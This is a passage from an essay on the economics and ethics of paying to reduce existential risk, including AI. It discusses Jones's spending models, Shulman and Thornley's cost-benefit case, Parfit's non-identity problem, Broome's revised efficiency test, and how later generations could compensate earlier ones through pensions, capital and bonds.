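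This doesn't refute the simpler argument about willingness to pay. Americans who each value their lives at $10 million would together pay about $33 billion to reduce the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. Whether they should spend anything depends on the price. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion buys a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, which is $4 billion per thousandth. In Jones's baseline, even the first thousandth costs about $80 billion. The two works reach similar conclusions from prices that differ by a factor of twenty, but only the lower price would justify the spending on selfish grounds.

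Nobody has measured the price, and it isn't clear what the money would buy. Commenting on Jones's paper in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari notes that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, but it is much less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Most proposals for making AI safer also change how AI develops, so spending on safety is hard to separate from a decision to develop AI more slowly. For comparison, he puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP. He also asks whether people should act on a single probability when experts disagree so much. Someone who plans for the worst probability she finds plausible would spend more than Jones's agent does.

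### Share of the benefit and share of the effort

In Jones's condition, selfish spending depends on the absolute value of survival to the people who pay, the size of the risk and the price of reducing it, not on the share of the total benefit those people capture. Adding a trillion later people to those who benefit makes that share far smaller but does not change selfish spending. A world state that captures a millionth of the benefit might therefore make most of the effort that later generations would want, or none of it.

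We can use Equation (6) to calculate how much effort would be missing. The first row of the table below counts only the value of survival to the living. The other rows multiply that value, as if later people could pay in full or the living cared about them equally. A multiple of five roughly fits a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, and a multiple of a million is close to what Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would imply. The middle columns use Jones's equation as he wrote it, and the last two include the cost of all ten years.

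| Value at stake, as a multiple of the value to the living | Spending, Jones's equation | Removable risk removed | Spending, all ten years' cost | Removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% of GDP | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 8.3% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 99.5% | 60% | 98.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 96% | 99.9% |

Shulman and Thornley make two claims that we can check against these figures. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, commonly argue that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the living for minuscule reductions in risk. They imagine governments paying researchers high salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, building sealed colonies whose residents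 train to restart civilisation, and cutting pensions and medical care to pay for it all. Voters would throw out any government that tried this.

The table supports their claim about overshooting. If a million times as much is at stake, people should spend 96 to 98.5 per cent of their income on safety for ten years. In Jones's version, raising the multiple from a thousand to a million takes another 21 per cent of GDP a year and lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points. The model ignores the likelihood that such poverty would make civilisation less safe. But overshooting on this scale occurs only if the future is safe and populous. If later centuries stay as dangerous as this one might be, the multiple is about five, and the best level of spending is high but no longer absurd.

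Their second claim is that funding whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a longtermist policy. The table supports this claim less than the first. Even on Jones's generous accounting, selfish spending leaves a third of the removable risk, and the longtermist policy removes nearly all of that third. With the full cost included, selfish people remove none of the risk in the baseline.

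One of Shulman and Thornley's two reasons for their claim is that each safety measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then ends in existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research might halve the first chance, and a monitoring network might halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25. Jones's curve already includes this effect, because each dollar removes a fraction of the remaining risk, and the gap between the two policies is still large.

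Their argument therefore depends on their other reason, that the best ways to reduce existential risk are cheap enough to pass the ordinary cost-benefit test. By that test, living Americans should keep buying safety until reducing the risk by another thousandth of a percentage point costs more than $33 billion. Safety that costs more than that is left to people who care about later generations. "Almost as much" is true if little of the removable risk would cost more than that to remove. Shulman and Thornley give plausible examples of cheap measures, such as research on AI safety and stricter laboratory practice, but they don't estimate how much risk would remain after governments had paid for them.

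Living people have the strongest selfish reasons to prevent extinction when the danger is large and close, and self-interest justifies much less spending on small risks. An American should pay about $10 for their own safety to eliminate a one in a million chance that an asteroid kills everyone this century. If the whole country contributed, that would be enough for telescopes but not for much more. Someone who values later generations at a million times the living would pay far more to remove the same risk.

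### Countries acting alone

Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious figures it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone. If a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

In Jones's model a single representative person decides for everyone, which hides this problem. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that he doesn't say who would do the spending, and suggests that national governments are a natural choice. To see what one government would do, suppose that it takes a year of the whole world's output to remove half of the removable risk, that people everywhere have the same income and value their lives equally, and that no other country spends anything. For a country with a share n of world output, equation (6) becomes

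e^(6.93nx) = 4.23n(1 − x)²

A country acting alone pays its own costs in full, but each percentage point of its income buys only n times as much safety as a percentage point of the world's income, where n is its share of world output. It spends nothing unless 4.23n is greater than 1, so it must produce at least 24 per cent of the world's output. A country that produces 4 per cent should spend nothing. One that produces 25 per cent should spend 1.5 per cent of its own output, which removes less than 3 per cent of the removable risk.

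If four countries of that size make up the world and choose at the same time, each can count on some protection from the others, so each spends even less, about 0.6 per cent. Together they remove about 4 per cent of the removable risk. A world state with the same selfish citizens would spend 15.8 per cent and remove two thirds. A bargain among living people would therefore remove most of the removable risk without payment from later generations. These figures use Jones's original accounting. With ten years of cost, neither the four countries nor the world state would spend anything.

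The result depends on the assumption about world output. If a year of American output were enough to remove half of the removable risk, the United States would spend 15.8 per cent by itself, and smaller countries could be protected without paying. The United States also gains from acting alone on cheap measures, at the price Shulman and Thornley give, and international agreement matters only for more expensive ones.

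Self-interest can also fail inside a country. Shulman and Thornley note that nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but hardly anyone has a self-interested reason to work for one, because a campaigner carries much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. They hope that longtermists will do this work, since longtermists also care about later generations and so have a reason to take on the burden.

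### Refuges and other goods for later people

Some measures do little for living people, however much is spent on them. A refuge is a large shelter, stocked and staffed so that its occupants can survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 people, and there is a 1 per cent chance over a decade of a catastrophe that would kill everyone outside. The refuge saves an expected 100 lives, worth $700 million at $7 million each. If it costs $1.65 billion a year, or $16.5 billion over the decade, living people get about four cents of benefit for each dollar spent. Yet the same refuge might allow humanity to recover from a catastrophe that would otherwise cause extinction, which could be worth more to later people than any vaccine programme.

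Shulman and Thornley accept that a policy based only on saving lives in the near term would not pay for refuges, which they class as "pure longtermist goods". They propose also counting altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. The Department of Justice set some precedent for this when it assessed rules on access to buildings and considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

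With refuges, the small share of the benefit that living people capture does lead to small effort, because they have almost no selfish reason to build them. The $5 figure is an illustration, not a survey result. The difference between protecting living people and protecting later generations also affects how governments divide a safety budget. Ord puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent. Living people who fear for their own lives should therefore care a great deal about nuclear war. Someone who cares mainly about later generations would move some of the money for preventing nuclear war to pandemics and artificial intelligence, although a nuclear war could also leave survivors less able to withstand the next danger.

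### When the living gain from the risk

So far, making the world safer has cost living people only money. But some dangerous technologies might also make them richer or let them live longer, and in those cases safety means giving up these gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI.

In his simplest model, each year of using the technology raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Americans now value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people grow richer. People should keep using the technology until the ratio reaches ten (the growth rate divided by the risk), when another year of growth is no longer worth the danger.

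How long people should use a technology that makes them richer but risks extinction depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the technology is twice as dangerous, they should not use it at all in either case.

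In Jones's second model, people face a single gamble at the start, and they should accept a much higher risk of extinction if the technology also lengthens their lives. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent to raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. If the technology also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, they should accept up to 29 per cent. This is because more consumption adds little to a life beyond a certain point, but a year of life saved from cancer is worth as much as a year lost to extinction. Jones writes the model for a planner who cares about the whole population, but with his numbers the same formula also describes a selfish person who discounts her future wellbeing by 1 per cent a year.

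If the technology only raises consumption, more concern for the future makes people more cautious, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. But if the technology also halves the death rate, Jones finds that a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because the longer lives of all later generations count too.

That last result compares using the technology now with never using it. Jones mentions that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen. But someone with a 1 per cent chance of dying each year has nearly a 10 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year delay and missing the benefits. A person born in 2100 loses nothing by the delay and is more likely to exist because of it. So the living may want to go ahead at a level of risk that later people would pay them to avoid.

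It might even be impossible to pay them enough. With a coefficient of 2, Jones finds that immediate and unlimited consumption is worth a risk of only 7 per cent. Together with his figure of 29 per cent, this implies that people who expect the longer lives would not permanently give up the technology for any amount of consumption unless the risk of extinction were above about 24 per cent. They would ask less for a delay of a few years, but much of what they would lose is time alive, and more consumption is a poor substitute for that.

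## Whether people who may never exist can be parties to a trade

When an owner turns down an offer for her house, the buyer still exists and can look elsewhere. In the trade that Bostrom imagined, later people would repay the present generation for spending on safety. If the present generation refuses and extinction follows, those people will never exist. If it accepts, they will exist partly because of the deal. It is therefore unclear whether they can gain from the deal or lose from its failure.

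### The non-identity effect

Even policies that have nothing to do with extinction change who is later born. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, claimed that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived within a month of when they did, because the egg and sperm would have been different. Anything that alters people's daily lives alters when they conceive children and, before long, whom they have them with. These changes spread from one generation to the next, and Parfit thought that after one or two centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asked how many of us could say that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

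Parfit's main example is a community that uses up its resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then, for many centuries, much worse than it would have been. But the people in those later centuries have lives worth living, and they would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. So the policy is not worse for them, or for anyone else. Parfit still thought it just as objectionable as if it had been worse for them.

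Parfit defended this judgement with a choice between two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child, and treat it. The other would test women before they conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months until it passes. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without a disability instead of 1,000 with one. Cancelling the first would be worse for the particular children doctors would have cured, while cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, because the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, and said he knew more people who agreed than disagreed.

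A safety programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars would also change where people work and when they have children, so the whole population would eventually consist of different people, even if the danger never came. This weakens the earlier point that an asteroid in 2150 would kill people who would be alive by then anyway. If the present generation refuses to pay, many of the people the asteroid kills will exist only because of that refusal. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) describes a cheap energy policy that causes deadly floods and hurricanes several centuries later. The policy is not worse for anyone living then, even those who die in the floods. On a strict person-affecting view, a safety programme can benefit only people alive now and those born soon enough to exist with or without it.

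Extinction is a harder case than any of these because it changes how many people live as well as which ones. For choices that leave the number the same, Parfit proposed that an outcome is worse if the people in it have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead. This principle explains what is wrong with using up the resources if the number of people stays the same. But it cannot be used to rank survival against extinction, because extinction leaves no later lives to compare.

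Parfit's 2017 essay describes a way humanity could go extinct without anyone dying early. Everyone alive chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but makes them infertile. Human history ends when they die. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone must accept that nothing is bad about this ending. Parfit thought this view was deeply but not obviously mistaken.

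### The Pareto test with a missing person

Suppose Ann is alive now, and Ben will exist only if Ann pays for safety. Paying lowers her wellbeing by two units, and Ben somehow gives two units back to her. The numbers measure how well each life goes as a whole, with zero for a life that contains nothing good or bad.

| | Ann refuses and humanity ends | Ann pays for safety and Ben repays her |
|---|---|---|
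| Ann | 50 | 50 |
| Ben | does not exist | 48 |

Ann is indifferent, so the trade is a Pareto improvement only if Ben prefers it. To show that he gains, we would have to compare his 48 with his welfare if Ann refuses, but in that case he never exists and has no level of welfare. Writing zero in the empty cell would mean that Ben exists with zero welfare, rather than that he never exists. We therefore cannot use this test to determine whether the trade is a Pareto improvement.

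Rewording the test does not help much. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, the philosopher John Broome considers two ways of stating it when populations differ. Under the first, a change passes if at least one person who would exist without it gains and no such person loses. If Ben repaid three units, Ann would end up with 51 and the trade would pass. But it would also pass if Ben's life were miserable, because the rule ignores anyone who would exist only if the change were made. Broome rejects this version as plainly false.

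Under the other version, a change is an improvement if everyone who exists after it is at least as well off as before and at least one of them is better off. Ben has no earlier level of wellbeing, so the trade cannot meet this condition. Broome thinks that this version may be true but that it cannot be applied when a policy changes who is born. In the case of extinction, it does apply to the move from survival to extinction, because Ann is the only person who exists after that move and she also exists before it. If Ben repaid her nothing, she would have 48 with safety and 50 without it, so the move would count as an improvement. The quality of Ben's life makes no difference to the result under either version.

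We could instead wait until Ben exists and ask him. If he is glad to be alive, he prefers the trade, and since Ann doesn't mind, it passes. The difficulty is that people under nearly any policy will tend to prefer the policy that produced them. A strict safety programme and a lax one lead to different later populations, and if each prefers its own programme, each programme counts as an improvement on the other. Broome has also shown that counting only the people who exist in both outcomes can lead in a circle. Take three outcomes with two people in each:

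- In the first, Ann has a bad life and Ben a good one.
- In the second, Ben has a bad life and Cal a good one.
- In the third, Cal has a bad life and Ann a good one.

Only Ben exists in both the first and second outcomes, and he prefers the first. Only Cal exists in both the second and third, and she prefers the second. Only Ann exists in both the third and first, and she prefers the third. The first outcome is then better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

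### Broome's revised idea of efficiency

These problems matter for policy because economists normally infer from an externality that someone could gain without anyone losing. Broome once used this inference to argue that the world could deal with climate change without anyone making a sacrifice, but he later saw that the non-identity effect undermines it. If the population were fixed, some way of cutting emissions and redistributing goods would benefit one person and harm nobody. But redistributing goods changes who is born, so the intended beneficiary may never exist. Emissions could then be efficient by the usual definition, even though they leave later people with worse lives than later people could have had.

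One possible repair is to pair off the people in the two outcomes, whoever they are, and ask whether each is at least as well off as her partner. Broome rejects this because people differ in temperament. If cutting emissions happens to lead to the birth of some "congenitally grumpy" people, there might be no pairing that shows an improvement, even though the emissions would still have done harm. Pairing also requires the same number of people in both outcomes, and if humanity goes extinct, there is no one to pair with Ben.

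Broome's solution is to consider the resources future people receive rather than how well off they are. He keeps the ordinary Pareto test for present people, who include anyone who will exist whatever happens. In the simplest form of his definition, a change is an improvement if it passes that test among present people and leaves future people, taken together, at least as much of every good. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing who the future people are or how many there will be.

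This simple form is too strict for climate change. The obvious way to deal with emissions is to leave later people fewer roads and buildings but a cleaner atmosphere, which reduces one good to increase another. So Broome allows any mix of goods at least as beneficial as the original. His suggested test is whether the new mix could be divided among the original future population so that none of them would prefer their original share. With this test, most of what economists say about pricing emissions still holds.

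Broome admits that the revision makes these results much less significant. Present people lose nothing, but there is no guarantee that any future person will be well off. If the policy leads to more births, more people share the same resources, and every one of them might be worse off than everyone who would have lived otherwise. The mix of goods also has to suit the preferences of the original future population, who will never exist if the policy goes ahead. The results still support an appeal to self-interest, because the living can reduce the damage without sacrificing anything. Broome considers this useful because governments have been unwilling to make sacrifices for the climate.

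The revised definition does not extend well to extinction. If humanity ends, later people consume nothing, and any future in which people survive gives them at least that much. A programme that prevented extinction and benefited the living would therefore count as an improvement even if the only later people were a single starving family. The definition correctly rules out causing extinction, which would leave later people with nothing instead of something, but it counts preventing extinction as an improvement only if the living gain from it.

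Broome sets uncertainty aside, but most safety programmes only reduce a risk. Suppose a programme removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and the present generation repays itself out of the capital it would have left to later people. In 99 cases out of 100, no catastrophe was coming, and later people inherit less. The trade can benefit them only if we average over all the cases. If later people would inherit goods worth K, they receive 0.99K on average without the programme and K − p with it, where p is the payment. They gain as long as p is less than 1 per cent of K. But this average counts goods that would go unused because nobody was alive as a loss to later people. Looking at resources was supposed to avoid the question of whether anyone loses by never existing, but the averaging raises it again.

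### Two meanings of "would be willing to pay"

Bostrom supposed that future people might be willing to pay vast sums for their existence. Willingness to pay normally compares two situations that the same person could be in. Kelleher (2015), in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, gives the example of Brittany, who shares an office with a smoker and would pay him up to $10 to smoke one fewer cigarette a day. If she paid the full $10, she would be exactly as well off as she was before the deal. A person whose existence depends on the deal has no level of well-being before it to use in this comparison.

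Bostrom's phrase can be read as a claim about gratitude. Someone alive in 2300 exists, so she can say what she would give to the people who prevented extinction. Parfit thought that people whom we cause to exist with good lives have reasons to be grateful to us. But she might not offer a vast sum, because she already has her life and owes it to many others too. McMahan (2013) observes in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* that indefinitely many acts are necessary for any one person to exist. People alive today would not exist without the inventors of the railway, but few feel they owe those inventors the value of their whole lives.

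The phrase could also mean that merely possible people would bid for the chance to exist. If Ben could bid, he might offer nearly everything that makes his life worth living, and billions of people like him would together offer a vast sum. Nobody can make these bids, and Kelleher shows that imagining them doesn't settle what to do. The people who will be born if emissions continue would pay nothing to cut them, since they would then never exist. The people who would be born if emissions fell would pay a great deal. But if governments then decided to cut emissions, the first group would lose their future and want the decision reversed. Every option has winners and losers, and standard welfare economics cannot rank the options, which Kelleher calls "Pareto noncomparable".

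This problem also applies to extinction risk. Certain extinction would attract no bids, because nobody would owe their existence to it. But the present generation is choosing whether to run a risk, and if it does and humanity survives, people will be born who would not have existed under the safety programme, and they would bid against it. At a risk of 1 per cent, they have a 99 per cent chance of living if the present generation does nothing, and almost no chance if it acts. Adding up the imaginary bids would mostly weigh one possible population against another, so the total would be a poor measure of the value of safety.

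The gratitude reading is therefore more defensible. On that reading, Bostrom is predicting how generous actual people would be, and he gives no evidence for his prediction.

### Whether existence can benefit someone

Even if Ben is grateful, philosophers dispute whether he has gained anything. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) quotes Broome's argument that Ben has not. If living were better for Ben than never living, then never living would have been worse for him. But if he had never lived, there would have been no Ben for it to be worse for. So living cannot be better for him than never living.

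Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the conclusion does not follow. On their view, to say that living is better for Ben than never living is to state a relation between Ben and two states of affairs, which holds only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so they can exist even if they never come about, but Ben exists only if he lives. If he lives, he can truly say that living is better for him. If he never lives, the relation does not hold, because there is no Ben for anything to be worse for. They therefore accept that living is better for Ben without accepting the absurd claim that never living would have been worse for him.

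Broome seems to rely on the principle that if one outcome is better for someone than another, the other would be worse for her if it came about. This is true of everyday choices. If a warm house is better for you than a cold one, you would be worse off in the cold one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see no reason to apply the principle to an outcome in which the person does not exist. Their earlier paper, *Better to be than not to be?* (2012), supports this position with a theory on which one thing is better than another if it is fitting to prefer it. Somebody who cares about Ben could then have reason, for his sake, to prefer that he exists.

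McMahan agrees with Broome that existence cannot be better for a person than never existing, but he thinks it can still be good for her if the good things in her life outweigh the bad. He calls this an existential benefit, and it is usually noncomparative, meaning that she would not have been worse off without it. He argues that there is a moral reason to give people such benefits, but admits that it is difficult to say how much these benefits weigh against benefits to people who exist anyway.

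In 1984, Parfit thought one could defensibly claim or deny that existence can benefit someone, but he later accepted that it can. He argued that causing Sam to exist and suffer for fifty years would be bad for Sam, even though Sam would not otherwise have existed to be better off. If a terrible life can be bad for someone without a comparison to never existing, he concluded, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way. Parfit thought it inconsistent to accept the harm but deny the benefit, as some philosophers do, because this treats harms as intrinsic and benefits as comparative.

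If McMahan is right, the trade can be good for Ben, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because Ann only breaks even and existing is not better for Ben than never existing. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, the trade can be better for both sides, but only if it takes place. If Ann refuses, there will be nobody for whom her refusal was worse. An ordinary blocked trade does leave someone worse off. If lawyers' fees prevent Coase's neighbours from reaching a deal about the chimneys, one of them still has a house full of smoke. None of these accounts allows us to say that later people lose something when extinction prevents their deal, because those people never exist.

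### What the trade is worth on different population views

On the total view, it does not matter whether existing is better for Ben than never existing. If humanity survives, his good life raises total wellbeing from 50 to 98. The total is also 98 if Ben pays nothing, because Ann then has 48 and he has 50. The gain comes from Ben's existence, and the payment only determines who bears the cost of safety. Someone who holds the total view should therefore want Ann to act even if nobody repays her, and should care about the payment mainly as a way of persuading her.

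The size of the gain depends on how good a life must be before adding it makes the world better. Broome calls this the neutral level, which may differ from the level of a blank life. If it is 40, Ben's life without the repayment adds 10 units of value, far more than the two Ann loses. If it is 49, his life adds only one unit, and safety is not worth having. No payment could change this, because a payment moves wellbeing between Ann and Ben without increasing the total.

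Many people feel instead that adding a happy person is neither good nor bad. Broome argues that this cannot mean that the worlds with and without her are equally good. If survival with Ben at 48 and survival with Ben at 50 were both exactly as good as extinction, they would be equally good, but the second is plainly better. The feeling could mean that the two worlds cannot be ranked, at least when the added person's wellbeing is within some range. But then adding a person can offset a real loss to someone else. Suppose that lives at 20 and at 50 both fall in this range. Adding Ben at 20 while Ann stays at 50 would not make things worse than extinction. Ben at 50 with Ann at 48 is better than that, since total wellbeing is higher and more equally shared. So Ann's unpaid sacrifice does not make things worse than extinction either, even though she is worse off and Ben's existence was supposed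 to count for nothing. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

On the usual person-affecting view, Ben's life is no gain, and there may no longer be a trade that benefits both sides. In the opening example, the living need at least $60 billion in return for a programme worth $900 billion to later people. If only $50 billion of that benefit goes to people who will exist whatever happens, they would pay at most $50 billion, and no payment can leave everyone better off. If their share is worth $100 billion, a deal is possible at any price between $60 billion and $100 billion. These are the only later people who matter on this view, and most of them will be born fairly soon.

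This view also has an implication that is hard to accept. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare a future in which everyone has an excellent life with one in which the same number of different people have hellish lives. The people alive now are equally well off either way. If existence can be neither better nor worse for someone, and an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, then the happy future is no better than the hellish one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz keep the second claim but reject the first, so on their person-affecting view, survival can be better than extinction because it is better for the people who live in that future. Parfit also focused on people, but compared how much good each outcome does for whoever exists in it. He concluded that ending human history would probably make things very much worse. A person-affecting view therefore removes most of the trade's value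 only if it also denies that existence can benefit anyone.

### Kelleher's route to action without sacrifice

The non-identity effect has so far been an obstacle to the trade, but it might also make payment easier to justify. Kelleher rejects Broome's economic argument that climate change can be solved without sacrifice, and offers another in its place. Governments would cut emissions now and compensate the present generation by borrowing from the further future, so that the present generation consumes more and leaves less capital behind. The people who would have lived if emissions had continued are not worse off, because a policy cannot make someone worse off by ensuring that she never exists. Kelleher compares them to a child a couple considers having but decides not to have. The people who do live inherit less capital than they might have, but they would not have existed without the policy.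 The conclusion that nobody is worse off therefore doesn't depend on what anyone would have been willing to pay.

The same reasoning applies to protection from extinction. It applies even in the 99 cases in 100 in which no catastrophe was coming, because the people who inherit less in those cases would not have existed without the programme either. It does not apply to children alive now or people born in the next few years, most of whom would exist either way. If the present generation repays itself quickly by running down its capital, these people could bear part of the cost.

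Kelleher's main worry is that his argument makes it hard to see why climate change is a problem. If the present generation may leave the future worse than it could be because doing so makes nobody worse off, it is unclear why careless emissions are wrong. He answers that we have duties to make the world better as well as duties to particular people. Continued emissions would cause terrible suffering, and cutting them with compensation makes for a better future than continuing them, though a worse one than cutting them without compensation.

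That answer is harder to give for extinction. For climate change, we need only believe that it is better for later people to have good lives than for different people to have bad ones, which nearly everyone believes. If humanity went extinct because a generation chose to have no children, no later people would suffer. We can call this worse than survival for the sake of later people only if we believe it is better for there to be later people at all, which defenders of the usual person-affecting view deny. Someone who believes it can accept Kelleher's approach, in which the present generation takes its payment from people who had no chance to agree. He leaves it to economists to work out whether the living can borrow from people so far in the future.

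## How later people could pay earlier people

John Broome describes a way for later people to pay earlier people, even though the people of 2300 cannot send goods back to 2026. It relies on people's lives overlapping. Suppose P is old, Q is young, and R will be born after P has died. Q gives goods to P now, and decades later, when Q is old, R gives goods to Q. P has gained at R's expense, although the two were never alive together.

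Suppose P spends 10 units of goods on preventing a catastrophe and values the extra safety at 4 units. The catastrophe would happen in R's lifetime, and preventing it is worth 30 units to him. Assume R will exist either way, which sets aside the doubts about possible people. Q gains nothing from the prevention itself. She gives P 8 units now, and R gives her 9 units later.

| | Cost of prevention | Value of safety | Transfer now | Transfer later | Net gain |
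|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −10 | +4 | +8 | | +2 |
| Q | | | −8 | +9 | +1 |
| R | | +30 | | −9 | +21 |

Everyone comes out ahead. R's 9 units never reach P, whose extra consumption comes entirely from what Q gives up today.

Many countries could do this through their existing pension schemes. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, point out that such schemes move goods from the young to the old in every generation. To compensate today's older people for a sacrifice, a government could raise pensions now and promise today's workers equally generous pensions when they retire.

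R can also pass on the cost by collecting from someone younger when he is old. The sum grows at each step, because people who wait decades for their money want more back than they gave. If they want 2 per cent a year, the 8 units that Q gave become about 3,000 after 300 years. If the economy also grows by 2 per cent a year, 3,000 units will be the same fraction of income then as 8 units are now. If it grows more slowly, the debt takes up a growing share of income, and some generation has to pay part of it off.

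### Consuming more and leaving less

Broome and Foley explain a more direct form of payment with a story about two islands. The wind carries smog from factories on Windward Island to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is so strong that they can send nothing back. Cutting the smog would therefore help the Leeward Islanders but hurt the Windward Islanders, who could not be compensated. Although the smog is an externality, no change would leave both islands better off.

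Broome, in *Appendix to ‘Efficiency and future generations’*, concludes that, in general, harm to later generations leaves room for a Pareto improvement only if goods can pass backwards through overlapping lives. A promise of future goods helps present people only if they can exchange it for present goods. This matters for Bostrom's claim about a blocked trade, because if payment backwards were impossible, no trade could benefit both sides, and living people could make the future safer only by making themselves worse off.

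In the last version of the story, the Windward Islanders regularly float presents downwind, so they can cut the smog a little and keep some of the presents. Both islands can gain, even though nothing travels upwind. Present people similarly leave roads, cities and unused natural resources to their successors. If they pay for safety and leave less of everything else, later people have in effect paid them.

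In 2009 the economist Duncan Foley expressed this as GDP = K + C + E, where K is ordinary investment, C is the present generation's consumption, and E is spending on the climate (as set out in Lawlor 2016, *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*). Suppose output is 100, people consume 75 and invest 25, and a safety programme costs 5. If they pay for it out of investment, they still consume 75 but invest only 20, so later people inherit 5 units less capital. If capital earns 4 per cent a year, later people lose 0.2 units of income a year, and they gain from the exchange if the safety is worth more to them than that.

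Leaving less capital to later people can compensate the living, but it gives them no reason to prevent extinction, because they could consume the capital and still neglect the danger. A neighbour's £40 would likewise give Coase's builders no reason to take down the timber if they already had the money and could keep it either way. Payment through younger people does give the living a reason to act, because Q can refuse to give P anything until P has paid for prevention.

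It is also unclear how much people gain by leaving less. Broome and Foley cite evidence that people value leaving money to their heirs, since most people with wealth could turn it all into an income for life but don't. Someone who has freely chosen how much to leave should get about as much satisfaction from the last dollar she leaves as from the last dollar she spends, so moving a dollar from her bequest to her spending makes her no better off. She gains from paying for safety out of her bequest only if she thinks safety is a better gift to her heirs than the money. No family can protect only its own descendants from extinction, so a government has to arrange the exchange for everyone.

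### Bonds and the World Climate Bank

A government usually gets later people to pay earlier people by borrowing. It sells bonds, and some savers buy them instead of financing a factory or an office block. Interest rates rise, and firms drop the projects with the lowest returns. The government spends the money on prevention and on compensating people who lose by it. *Economists have needlessly produced climate war*, a VoxEU article by Kotlikoff and his co-authors, imagines the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg offering adults a similar deal as a bribe. The adults would adopt a high carbon tax and cut their other taxes by more, and her generation and later ones would pay higher taxes to service the deficits.

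Broome and Foley point out that everyone who lends to a government is alive at the time, although people often call this borrowing from the future. When the debt falls due, a future government will tax some future people to pay others. Future people as a whole lose because they inherit fewer factories and offices. If the borrowing neither reduced investment nor caused the young to give more goods to the old, it would transfer nothing from later people to earlier people.

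Broome and Foley want a World Climate Bank to borrow on this scale. Climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years, but fifty years counts as long-term in existing bond markets, and only a few national governments could borrow for 300 years on reasonable terms. The bank would pay interest from a global carbon tax or from a fixed share of national tax revenues. Countries that left the bank would also lose membership of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The bank could issue fifty-year bonds and keep replacing them, but its lenders would need just as much confidence in its future as if they were lending for 250 years.

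*Is there anything like “green bonds” for x-risk mitigation?*, a question on an online forum, asks whether the same idea could pay for protection from existential risk. A carbon tax both discourages emissions and raises money for the bank, but most work on pandemics or asteroids has no comparable tax. A bank for existential safety would therefore depend more on general taxation.

### How much later people could pay

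Neither pensions nor bonds can give living people goods that nobody has produced yet. Over the years in which the present generation is alive, its total consumption is

C = Y + (K₀ − K₁) − L − M

Y is everything the world produces in those years, after replacing worn-out equipment. K₀ is the stock of capital and usable resources at the start, and K₁ is the stock at the end. L is what people born later consume while the present generation is still alive, and M is spending on safety. Payment from later people can increase C only by lowering K₁ or L, which means that living people leave less behind or the young people around them consume less.

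The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year. About a quarter of that, $30 trillion, is invested, and people and governments consume the other $90 trillion. Suppose that $20 trillion of the investment only replaces worn-out capital, and that the capital stock is worth four years' output, or $480 trillion. Net output is then $100 trillion a year. If living people have 40 years left on average and output doesn't grow, they could consume at most about $4,500 trillion, even if they used up all the capital and left nothing for people born later.

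If each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people offered $1,000 for their existence, the total would be $10 million trillion, or more than 80,000 years of present world output. That is about 2,000 times what living people could consume on these extreme assumptions. Economic growth would raise this limit, but not by nearly enough. Living people therefore could not receive the "vast sums" that Bostrom thought future people might offer them.

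The trade can go ahead without them. In the opening example, the living needed at least $60 billion from later people, which is 0.6 per cent of the world's net investment in one year. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $40 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent. Even if the programme were worth nothing to living people, they could cover its full cost by leaving later people slightly less capital.

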